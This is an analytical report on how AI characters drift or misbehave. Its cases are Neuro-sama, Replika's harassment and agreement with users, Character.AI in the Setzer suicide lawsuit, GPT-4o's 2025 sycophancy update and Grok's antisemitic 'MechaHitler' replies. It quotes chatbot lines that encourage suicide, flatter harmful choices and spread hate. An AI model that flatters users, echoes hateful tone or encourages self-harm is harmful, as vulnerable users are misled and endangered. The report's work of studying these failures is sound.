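Viewers' wishes for surprise and for a consistent character can be compatible, because a viewer may be unable to predict Neuro-sama's next line and still recognise it as typical. Some of the surprise comes from random sampling, while the model's weights and standing instructions keep its manner steady.

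Persona drift is hard to spot in Neuro-sama because its established manner is chaotic and disobedient, so almost any line can pass as typical. When it ignores Vedal's instructions, fans call it "teen rebellion", and when it repeats itself, they see a neglected child asking for attention. Wei and colleagues conclude that small inconsistencies are not a serious problem for such a character, because the community turns them into part of its development. That is good for the show, but it makes the audience unreliable at detecting drift, since people who are fond of a character and practised at explaining its oddities may explain away a real change.

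Viewers may also see a change that has not happened in the model. After Neuro-sama received a new avatar, one viewer complained that the old one had seemed "innocent but mischievous" and that the new one always appeared to be frowning. New artwork alone could produce that impression. Fans also invent traits. Among posts about the characters' personas, 31% on Reddit and 16% on YouTube concerned what Wei and colleagues call the "viewer-shaped persona". The best-known example is the belief that Evil Neuro is unloved, which fans based on its less frequent appearances. Such a belief can spread through jokes and drawings without any change to the software.

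A comment like "Neuro's become more evil than Evil lately, what happened?" can't show on its own whether the model has changed. Comparing the model's replies to a fixed set of questions over several months would be a better guide.

Fans' attachment to the character also makes it harder to repair. One commenter in Hu and Freeman's sample warned that big changes by Vedal might destroy the twins' personalities, "like a lobotomy". Hu and Freeman suggest presenting ethical improvements as events in the story, so that the character appears to learn from its mistakes while the developer updates the training data. This might well keep fans happy, but it would give them a story about growing up instead of a plain account of what had changed, and outsiders already struggle to tell repairs from drift.

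### N3on's AI stream

Neuro-sama's success has made AI streaming attractive to human streamers too. On 7 September 2026, the Kick streamer N3on announced his "last stream as a human being". An AI version of him would stream without end, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the video company Higgsfield. He added, "don't make me do anything that can jail me", which viewers could easily have read as an invitation to try.

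N3on called himself the first AI streamer in the world. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) notes that X users attached a correction to the post, pointing to Neuro-sama. N3on faced a backlash from people who thought he had sold out, and he told his audience the same day, "First off, it's not AI." He said he was still streaming in person every day and that the new stream gave people something to watch when he was offline.

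N3on did not explain how that fitted with his announcement. In November, the headline of *Man Sentenced To Almost Four Years In Prison For Using AI* (Grayson, 2026), an article about another man's sentence for impersonating N3on with AI, still described N3on as a streamer who had used AI to impersonate himself.

Whether the audience could steer the stream is also disputed. Net Influencer's *Streamer N3on Described His 24/7 AI Stream as ‘Innovative’* quotes a popular post saying that viewers could "actually influence what happens next". It also cites an unconfirmed account from a commenter who had watched the stream and saw only ready-made clips that changed every 15 to 30 seconds, with no live response to chat.

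N3on's stream is comparable to Neuro-sama's only if it responded to chat. If the commenter was right, chat could not have pushed the AI N3on into saying anything, and whoever prepared the clips would be mainly responsible for any offensive line. If the stream did respond to chat, N3on had put his name and face on a character that strangers could bait while he slept. Neither OpenAI nor Higgsfield had published details of how the stream worked.

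## Companion bots: Replika and Character.AI

A companion bot is a chatbot that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a companion to customise. On Character.AI, users talk to characters that they or other users created, so a popular character can be in thousands of separate conversations at once. In 2024 Replika reported more than 30 million registered users and Character.AI about 3.5 million visitors a day, according to Do and colleagues.

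When Neuro-sama makes a vile remark, thousands of people hear it and someone clips it, whereas a companion's remark reaches one person, who may never show it to anyone. That person's tastes and moods also shape most of the companion's context and stored notes. A stream's viewers influence a character in many different directions, but a companion's only user may influence it in the same direction for years.

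Outsiders see these conversations through app reviews, users' screenshots, researchers' samples of both, and extracts in court filings. People tend to review an app when it has pleased or angered them, and they sue when something terrible has happened, so uneventful conversations rarely become public.

### Harmful replies in shared screenshots

Zhang and colleagues based their four roles, from perpetrator to enabler, on posts to r/replika, the largest online forum for Replika's users, from the six years to 14 March 2023. Software extracted the text from users' screenshots, which gave 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 of these by hand, and GPT-4o then coded the other 33,390 using their definitions and examples. In total, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour by Replika.

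The 29% figure covers only excerpts that people chose to share, so it doesn't measure how often Replika's replies were harmful. It may be too high even for those excerpts. The human coders found harm in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they picked at random, or 22.7%. At about that rate, the full set would contain roughly 8,000 harmful excerpts. GPT-4o seems to have applied a looser standard than the human coders did.

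The paper's breakdown gives percentages of the harmful cases only. Dividing the same counts by all 35,390 excerpts gives much smaller figures.

| Type of behaviour | Cases | Share of harmful cases | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Relational transgression (such as disregard, control or infidelity) | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
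| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The cases vary greatly in seriousness. In one, Replika falsely told a user that the French Open is a golf tournament. In one of the worst, a user said they planned to die the next day and Replika encouraged them to do their best.

Users provoked some of this behaviour. In a popular challenge on the forum, they gave their Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do, and some reported that it acted out a murder. The paper gives examples of its four roles but doesn't count the cases in each, so readers can't tell from it how much of the harm users had requested or provoked.

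Sexual misconduct accounted for 1,678 cases, or 16.3% of the harmful ones. The category covers advances that continued after a user objected, and sexual conversations with minors. A separate source also provides evidence of this type of harm.

### Unwanted advances in app reviews

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied complaints instead of conversations. They collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. After discarding very short and longer reviews, they kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human coders rejected 240 as mistakes and analysed the remaining 800.

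Those 800 reviews make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected. Neither figure measures the share of users Replika harassed, since most users of an app never review it. The count probably also misses some complaints, because nobody checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had not flagged, apart from a test set of 500.

The paper's other percentages are shares of the 800 complaints, and one review could fall into several categories. In 22.1% of the complaints, the advances persisted despite the user's discomfort or refusal. Unwanted photos or requests for photos came up in 13.2%, and safety measures that didn't work in 10.6%. Some users had set their companion to be a friend or a brother, and it flirted with them anyway. The largest group, at 39.6%, gave too little detail to classify.

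Some of this misbehaviour was not emergent. In 93 reviews, users complained that the companion had started a romantic or sexual exchange and the app had then asked them to pay to continue. Some received a blurred intimate picture with a subscription offer. A language model can start flirting without anyone planning it, but Luka must have built the picture feature and the payment screen. The reviews don't show whether Luka intended the flirting to sell subscriptions.

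The timing also suggests that the product's features contributed. Complaints rose after September 2022, when Luka let avatars send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline points to December 2022, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars.

Some users blamed other users, as people had with Tay. One reviewer guessed that other people had turned the AI into a pervert, and Zhang and colleagues mention a theory on Reddit that "toxic users" were training "toxicbots". This theory has more support for Replika than it had for Tay. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said that by August 2021 Replika ran on a version of the language model GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback. If many users upvoted flirtatious replies, training could have made the model flirt with everyone.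 But users could also downvote replies, and several reviewers complained that downvoting had made no difference. Luka's records could show whether upvotes or downvotes had more effect.

### The removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that had returned sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject", as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*.

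Accounts differ on why Replika removed erotic chat. Zhang and colleagues attribute the removal to users' anger about unwanted advances. The Italian order is a more likely trigger, because users in all countries began reporting the loss within days of it, according to The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion*. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* quotes a more general explanation from Kuyda, that the company did not see how to make an unfiltered experience "really safe for everyone". Users answered that Replika's adverts had promised them erotic chat.

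Many users felt they had lost a companion rather than a feature. Lincoln Daily News' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes a man named Butterworth, who had designated himself and his Replika, Lily Rose, as married. After the change, he called her "a shell of her former self". PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes users mourning "lobotomized" companions, and some people quoted in *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* said their companions no longer seemed to remember who they were.

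Luka clearly caused the change, but exactly what it altered is less clear. A filter that blocked sexual messages would explain the stock refusals, but it would not directly explain the forgetfulness, or why users of the free version, which had never included erotic role-play, also reported different personalities. Luka may have adjusted its filters several times. Kuyda had also announced technical advances to Replika's model shortly before the trouble began, so some users may have been talking to a new model.

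A filter alone might still have made the companions seem colder. If the software kept each refusal in the context, the model would have been continuing a conversation in which its character had just rejected the user, making a distant reply more likely.

To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, 3,072 from before 3 February and 9,721 from after. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Many of the posts classified as joyful were actually ironic jokes, nostalgia or ways around the filter. The share of posts containing mental health terms rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63. There was no similar shift in tone during the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the removal is a convincing cause. But people who post on Replika forums are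 probably more attached to their companions than most users are.

The researchers also ran experiments on why such changes hurt. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that left their companion either unchanged or cold and rejecting. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. When the company also offered to restore the old version, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39. In another experiment, participants imagined that their companion had only become better at understanding language. Their sense that it was no longer the original averaged 46 out of 100, compared with 18 for no change.

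These were reactions to imagined updates, but they suggest that users judge whether a companion is still the same partly by how it treats them. They also show that an improvement can make users feel they have lost the original, so that feeling is poor evidence of a fault.

On 24 March, Luka let users who had signed up before February restore their old Replikas, including the erotic role-play. By removing the role-play, Luka had changed the character for everyone to address a fault in some conversations. Complaints of sexual harassment in the app reviews had since fallen significantly, but people who had wanted the role-play were grieving.

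### The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that Google had helped develop and finance the product.

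Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play with her son and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it was not human or that he needed to talk to someone who could help. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the family, alleges that a character urged him to stay "loyal" and not to engage with "other women", and that the system repeatedly steered conversations back to suicide. These allegations all come from the family's side, and the case ended without a trial.

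The complaint also reproduces messages. In one exchange, reported by KTVZ, the character asked Sewell whether he had been considering suicide. When he expressed a doubt about it, the character replied, "Don't talk that way", and then said this was "not a good reason not to go through with it". ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* quotes the last exchange, in which he promised to come home to the character and asked what it would say if he could do so right away. It answered, "Please do, my sweet king." According to the lawsuit, he died moments later.

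The earlier exchange is clearer evidence of a failed safeguard. It mentioned suicide outright, and the character raised the subject, so even a simple check for the word could have interrupted the conversation and displayed a helpline. The last exchange is harder to interpret because neither side mentioned suicide in it. Taken alone, the character's reply is what a model would likely write to continue a love story. Its meaning depends on what Sewell had said before, and the published extracts don't show whether any of that was still in the model's context. A reply that was ordinary for the story could still be disastrous for a boy who had talked about killing himself, and the lawsuit was about offering him such a product without protections.

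A court filing has some advantages over a screenshot on social media, because lawyers risk penalties for inventing quotations and the company can check them against its own logs. But lawyers choose extracts to win a case, and nothing in the 93-page complaint shows how often the character discouraged Sewell or talked about something else. The extracts also can't establish whether the conversations caused his death, because a transcript doesn't show what would have happened without them.

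Character.AI said that it cared deeply about users' safety and had added protections for children and suicide-prevention resources. Its lawyers argued in court that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", Legal Newsline reports. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output, according to Middle Tennessee State University.

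Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let others go ahead, including one for wrongful death (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so Conway did not find that the chatbot had caused the death.

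Court filings on 7 January 2026 showed that the parties had reached "a mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, in which families alleged that chatbots had harmed their children. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. A trial might have put the full conversations before experts and a jury. Without one, the public record of Sewell's case consists mostly of the plaintiffs' extracts and the company's general statements.

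### Restrictions, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in stages. According to Do and colleagues, it introduced a version for teenagers that restricted romantic and mature conversations, then limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for them by late November. The final step removed the risk of a harmful conversation for anyone the company correctly identified as a minor, but it also ended existing relationships, which some users found very distressing.

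Do and colleagues found that, across platforms, suicidal expression, loneliness and stress rose more in the related Reddit communities when a change removed or severely restricted the features that sustained a relationship. They measured communities rather than individuals, so their results can't show whether any one teenager was worse off without the app. The results do suggest that a company should plan a safety restriction as carefully as any other change to a companion, with notice and help for the people losing that companion.

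Character.AI also changed its service for adults, removing some characters after copyright claims and introducing a new model called PipSqueak 2. Users complained in the company's feedback thread that the characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. The characters had kept their names but now ran on a different model, as happened when *Nothing, Forever* switched from Davinci to Curie.

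Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs is an investment vehicle formed in November, and its bid included $24.7 million in cash. A court was due to decide whether to approve the deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

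The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, DC, had set nine conditions for handling users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form the company gave bidders, though the court could still add privacy terms to its order.

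A new owner could also change the models or filters, which would alter millions of companions at once. The logs it would acquire are the best existing record for researchers of how these characters behaved over months. They are also private conversations, and users who confided in a companion did not expect a bankruptcy court to decide who would own the logs.

### Agreement over months

When a user praised Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS, Replika replied, "I love him too." Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of an enabler, and report that some users worried about the app's "positivity bias". Luka intended Replika to be supportive, marketed it as "The AI companion who cares", and designed it to adapt to each user's personality. Siding with the user was therefore part of the design rather than a drift into the user's views, though Luka presumably did not intend Replika to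 agree with praise for a Nazi.

Whether the companion also drifted depends on how it behaved earlier. Suppose a user says in October that she is worthless, and her companion agrees. If it would have agreed in March too, her mood has changed but the companion hasn't, and its old habit of agreeing has become dangerous. If it would have argued with her in March, it has drifted, and the likely causes include its stored notes and the long conversation in its context. Telling these cases apart requires dated logs from one relationship. The Reddit excerpts are usually a few exchanges long, and the extracts in the Setzer complaint were chosen to show harm rather than change.

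The app reviews suggest that some of Replika's worst behaviour was present from the start of users' relationships with it. Of the 800 complaints, 79 described sexual behaviour unusually early, in one case within five minutes. Many of the advances also continued after users said no, so they can't be explained as Replika simply giving users what they wanted.

Natangelo offers a reason to count some agreement as both drift and design. He argues that a model trained to please tends to put the latest message ahead of its earlier commitments, including those to accuracy and safety. A companion meant to be a caring friend might give way a little in each conversation until it no longer acted like one. Each reply would fit the instruction to be supportive, but the cumulative result would not be what the developer intended. His argument is conceptual, and he did not measure how often this happens.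 Training on users' ratings can also produce excessive agreement, as it did with GPT-4o in 2025, but it does so by making the model more agreeable with everyone from the first message.

A developer could test for drift by giving the model the same worrying message twice, once with an empty context and once with notes from a user's past six months. If both replies were equally agreeable, the notes would not be causing the agreement. Bensal and colleagues' results give some reason to expect more agreement when the notes are present, though they did not simulate users who had confided in a companion for six months.

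## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: two failures with published explanations

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In July, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, paused its replies. Both companies explained their failures in more detail than Microsoft ever did for Tay. OpenAI mainly blamed a change in training, which alters a model's weights, while xAI blamed a few lines of instructions, which alter only the context.

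### Four days of flattery

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

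Other replies could have hurt someone. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes ChatGPT reassuring people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". The reassurance is a better example of emergent misbehaviour, because this user asked for the harmful affirmations, while someone who only mentions stopping their medication has not asked for praise.

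By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A much fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

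### How ratings became a reward

After pre-training, OpenAI fine-tunes each new version of GPT-4o on good sample replies, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own replies. These signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, and the mix determines what the model learns to do.

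The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen without anyone choosing flattery, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The primary signal gives an honest criticism 8 and a flattering reply 5, while the ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7 to 6, but if they count for half, the flattering reply does, by the same margin. OpenAI did not publish its actual weightings, so outsiders can't tell how close the old mix was to favouring flattery.

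Besides the new signal, the update included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said each change may have contributed to the flattery. It said stored memories had made the problem worse in some conversations, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report more simply that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

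Users' ratings of ChatGPT fed into training that changed the model for everyone, including people who had never rated a response. Some Replika users had suspected this kind of influence when they blamed other people's votes for their companions' flirting. Neuro-sama's paying viewers have less direct influence, because their money rewards Vedal and changes the character's weights only if he acts on it.

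### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI tested the update in several ways, including offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

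OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing the results with those for the existing one. A candidate that employees called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because, much like the new reward signal, they measured whether users liked the replies. Counting return visits doesn't solve the problem either. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one were less likely to say they should apologise and more likely to say they would use it again. A model that has learnt to please people will do well on any test of user satisfaction,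 whether or not it has become more useful.

The only check that picked up a problem was the least formal one, OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch and judge how it comes across. The company wrote that some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but that they had not explicitly looked for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team also set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI's managers knew roughly what was wrong.

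OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B tests had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". It said that problems with personality, deception, hallucination or reliability could now block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider trials with volunteers before some releases, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

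These rules would probably have stopped HH, but they rely on somebody noticing the fault. VentureBeat quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model whose praise was more believable could pass both the vibe check and the A/B test.

### The version that OpenAI restored

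OpenAI described the restored model, a late-March version called GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were at fault. In March, he and other OpenAI leaders had also received a large number of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding.

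The ratings signal OpenAI introduced in April can't have caused flattery in March. Either GG's training had a related fault that OpenAI did not describe, or the model already tended to flatter and the April update made it worse. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asked what sycophancy tests would have found if the company had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem.

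Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was the default for only about four days, so it can't account for conversations that lasted weeks or months. The cases alone also don't establish how many of these people would have had a crisis without a chatbot.

The system prompt is another possible cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) covers two leaked versions, from before and after the Sunday night edit. The earlier one told ChatGPT to adapt "to the user’s tone and preference" as a conversation went on. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote at the time that the update had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". But in its account of 2 May, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt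 only as part of the fix.

OpenAI wrote that it edited the prompt to reduce "much of the negative impact", and it then restored the old model anyway, which suggests that the weights contributed to the flattery too. But OpenAI may have been in a hurry and done both to be safe. Between Sunday night and the end of the rollback, some users briefly had the new weights with the edited prompt. OpenAI could compare those replies with Saturday's to estimate how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from the weights, but it has not published such a comparison.

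The commercial pressure behind the original decision continued. OpenAI had changed what could block a launch, but it still used return visits as a measure of success. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating and did better when researchers simulated mental health crises. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

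### Grok's "white genocide" replies

Grok has a more obvious audience than ChatGPT because people on X can tag its account in a public thread, where anyone can read its reply. *Asking Grok* (2026) dates this feature to 7 March 2025. Many people ask it to check a claim or settle an argument, and some ask it to make fun of them.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had not asked about it. The term refers to a conspiracy theory that there is a campaign to exterminate white South Africans. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the account's system prompt. According to the statement in IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change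 had bypassed the company's review process.

This explanation fits the behaviour well, since a badly worded line about one subject in a system prompt can bring that subject into any conversation. In February, according to PolitiFact, X users had discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked about people who spread misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change for that as well.

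But xAI did not publish the altered lines or say who had written them. Outsiders therefore could not test whether adding those lines to the prompt reproduced the replies, and they had only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. The replies surprised Grok's users, but they were not emergent in the ordinary sense if an employee had told Grok to talk about the subject. The employee may still not have expected Grok to bring it up in answer to unrelated posts.

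The same month, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had not made clear whether this was connected to the edit of 14 May.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad replies around the clock. Seven weeks later, Grok failed much more seriously.

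### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, the company added lines to the published prompt. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that the new lines instructed Grok to treat opinions in the media as biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok wrongly said that a woman in a screenshot was "Cindy Steinberg" and that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok had tagged seemed to have no connection with her. Grok also wrote "Every damn time" about the surname. When users asked what it meant, it said that people with such names, "often Jewish", kept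 turning up in extreme left-wing activism (quoted by CBS News). In another post, it named Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate".

By the end of the day, Grok was also calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. xAI deleted many of the posts and paused Grok's replies that evening.

A longer explanation appeared on Grok's account late on Friday. Willison (2025), who reproduced it, credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". Maginative judged that people at xAI had written it. That seems right, because it describes an internal investigation. The confusion is understandable, since the apology appeared under the name of the character that misbehaved.

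Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also quotes at length from the statement, which traces the failure to an update xAI made to code "upstream" of the account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update restored old instructions that the company no longer meant to use, and these changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. The instructions were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day.

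xAI noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and looked for the instructions responsible. It used ablations, a method in which engineers remove part of a system and see what changes. Here that would mean deleting a line from the instructions, giving the model the same posts again, and checking whether the hateful replies stopped. xAI singled out three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

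According to xAI, the instruction to be engaging led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases and give unethical opinions to hold a user's interest. The instruction about tone made it follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

Microsoft had said that Bing Chat sometimes reflected a user's tone, but that was a tendency of the model, whereas xAI had instructed Grok in writing to match tone. The instruction was also riskier on X than in a private chat, where the tone usually comes from one user. The tone of a thread on X can come from many strangers and from Grok's own earlier replies, so once Grok had written one antisemitic joke, a second would match the tone.

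### What outsiders could check

xAI's account is precise about lines and hours, but the company published only its conclusions. It did not say how many posts it had tested or how often Grok gave a hateful answer with and without each passage. Nobody outside could tell whether one line was enough to cause the trouble or whether it took all three.

xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, but when Willison searched their published history for *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he did not find the passage about offending people who are politically correct. This doesn't contradict xAI's account, since the old instructions may have dated from before it began publishing or may have been in a separate part of the software, but it does show that the published prompt did not include everything the model was given. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison argued that it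 should update automatically whenever the live prompt changed.

The dates are a bigger difficulty. A news report from the time, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, called the Hitler posts the latest example of hateful replies by Grok "in recent days". An update at 11 p.m. on 7 July can't have caused the earlier replies. The lines xAI had openly added over the weekend are an obvious alternative cause, and the one about politically incorrect claims closely resembles a passage the company later blamed. xAI's statement doesn't list that line among the causes. The old instructions may have made an existing problem much worse.

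Musk offered a different explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". People were baiting it by then, but Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok also mentioned "Cindy Steinberg" unprompted in other posts. Compliance doesn't explain those posts, and matching the tone of a civil thread wouldn't produce them either. Grok can search X, so it may have been finding its own earlier posts or other people's comments on them.

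Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, had a similar problem within days. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. xAI also found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said. *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently* (Willison, 2025) reproduces xAI's corrections from GitHub. These instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to base its answers on its own analysis rather than the beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Bing Chat had also read about its own misconduct through search, but the evidence for Grok 4 is better because users could ask the same simple question and see which instructions xAI had added to fix the problem.

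A large sample of Grok's replies gives xAI's point about tone some independent support. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads that included Grok between March and early October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, most often for obscene language. Three people read all 366 and found that they mostly fell into two patterns. In one, a user told Grok to play a character, for example by asking for a translation with curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In the other, a user swore and Grok swore back, sometimes while giving a factual answer, as in a reply about boiling meat.

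Grok also showed these patterns outside the 16 hours xAI described. In one of the flagged replies, it calls a user "dipshit" and refers to 17 March as "today". So the code update of 7 July can't fully explain why Grok talks like this, though similar instructions may have been in use in March.

The sample is much less useful for studying the antisemitic replies. It covers 8 July, but the software flagged no threats or identity attacks in all seven months. In July the researchers collected about 150 conversations every six hours, which would give only about 400 from the period of those replies, and they could not recover deleted posts. The software may also have failed to recognise a phrase like "every damn time" as antisemitic.

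### Changing weights and changing instructions

Engineers can test an instruction in minutes by deleting it and rerunning the model. They can't remove a reward signal this way, because it has already slightly changed an enormous number of weights, along with every other signal in the same training run. To find out how much the ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and compare the results. xAI had an easier problem, which may be partly why it could name three passages while OpenAI wrote that several changes "may have played a part".

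The repairs differed for the same reason. xAI could remove the old instructions and leave the rest of the model unchanged. OpenAI could edit the prompt within hours, but it could undo the training only by restoring an entire earlier version of the model, which limited how far back it was willing to go.

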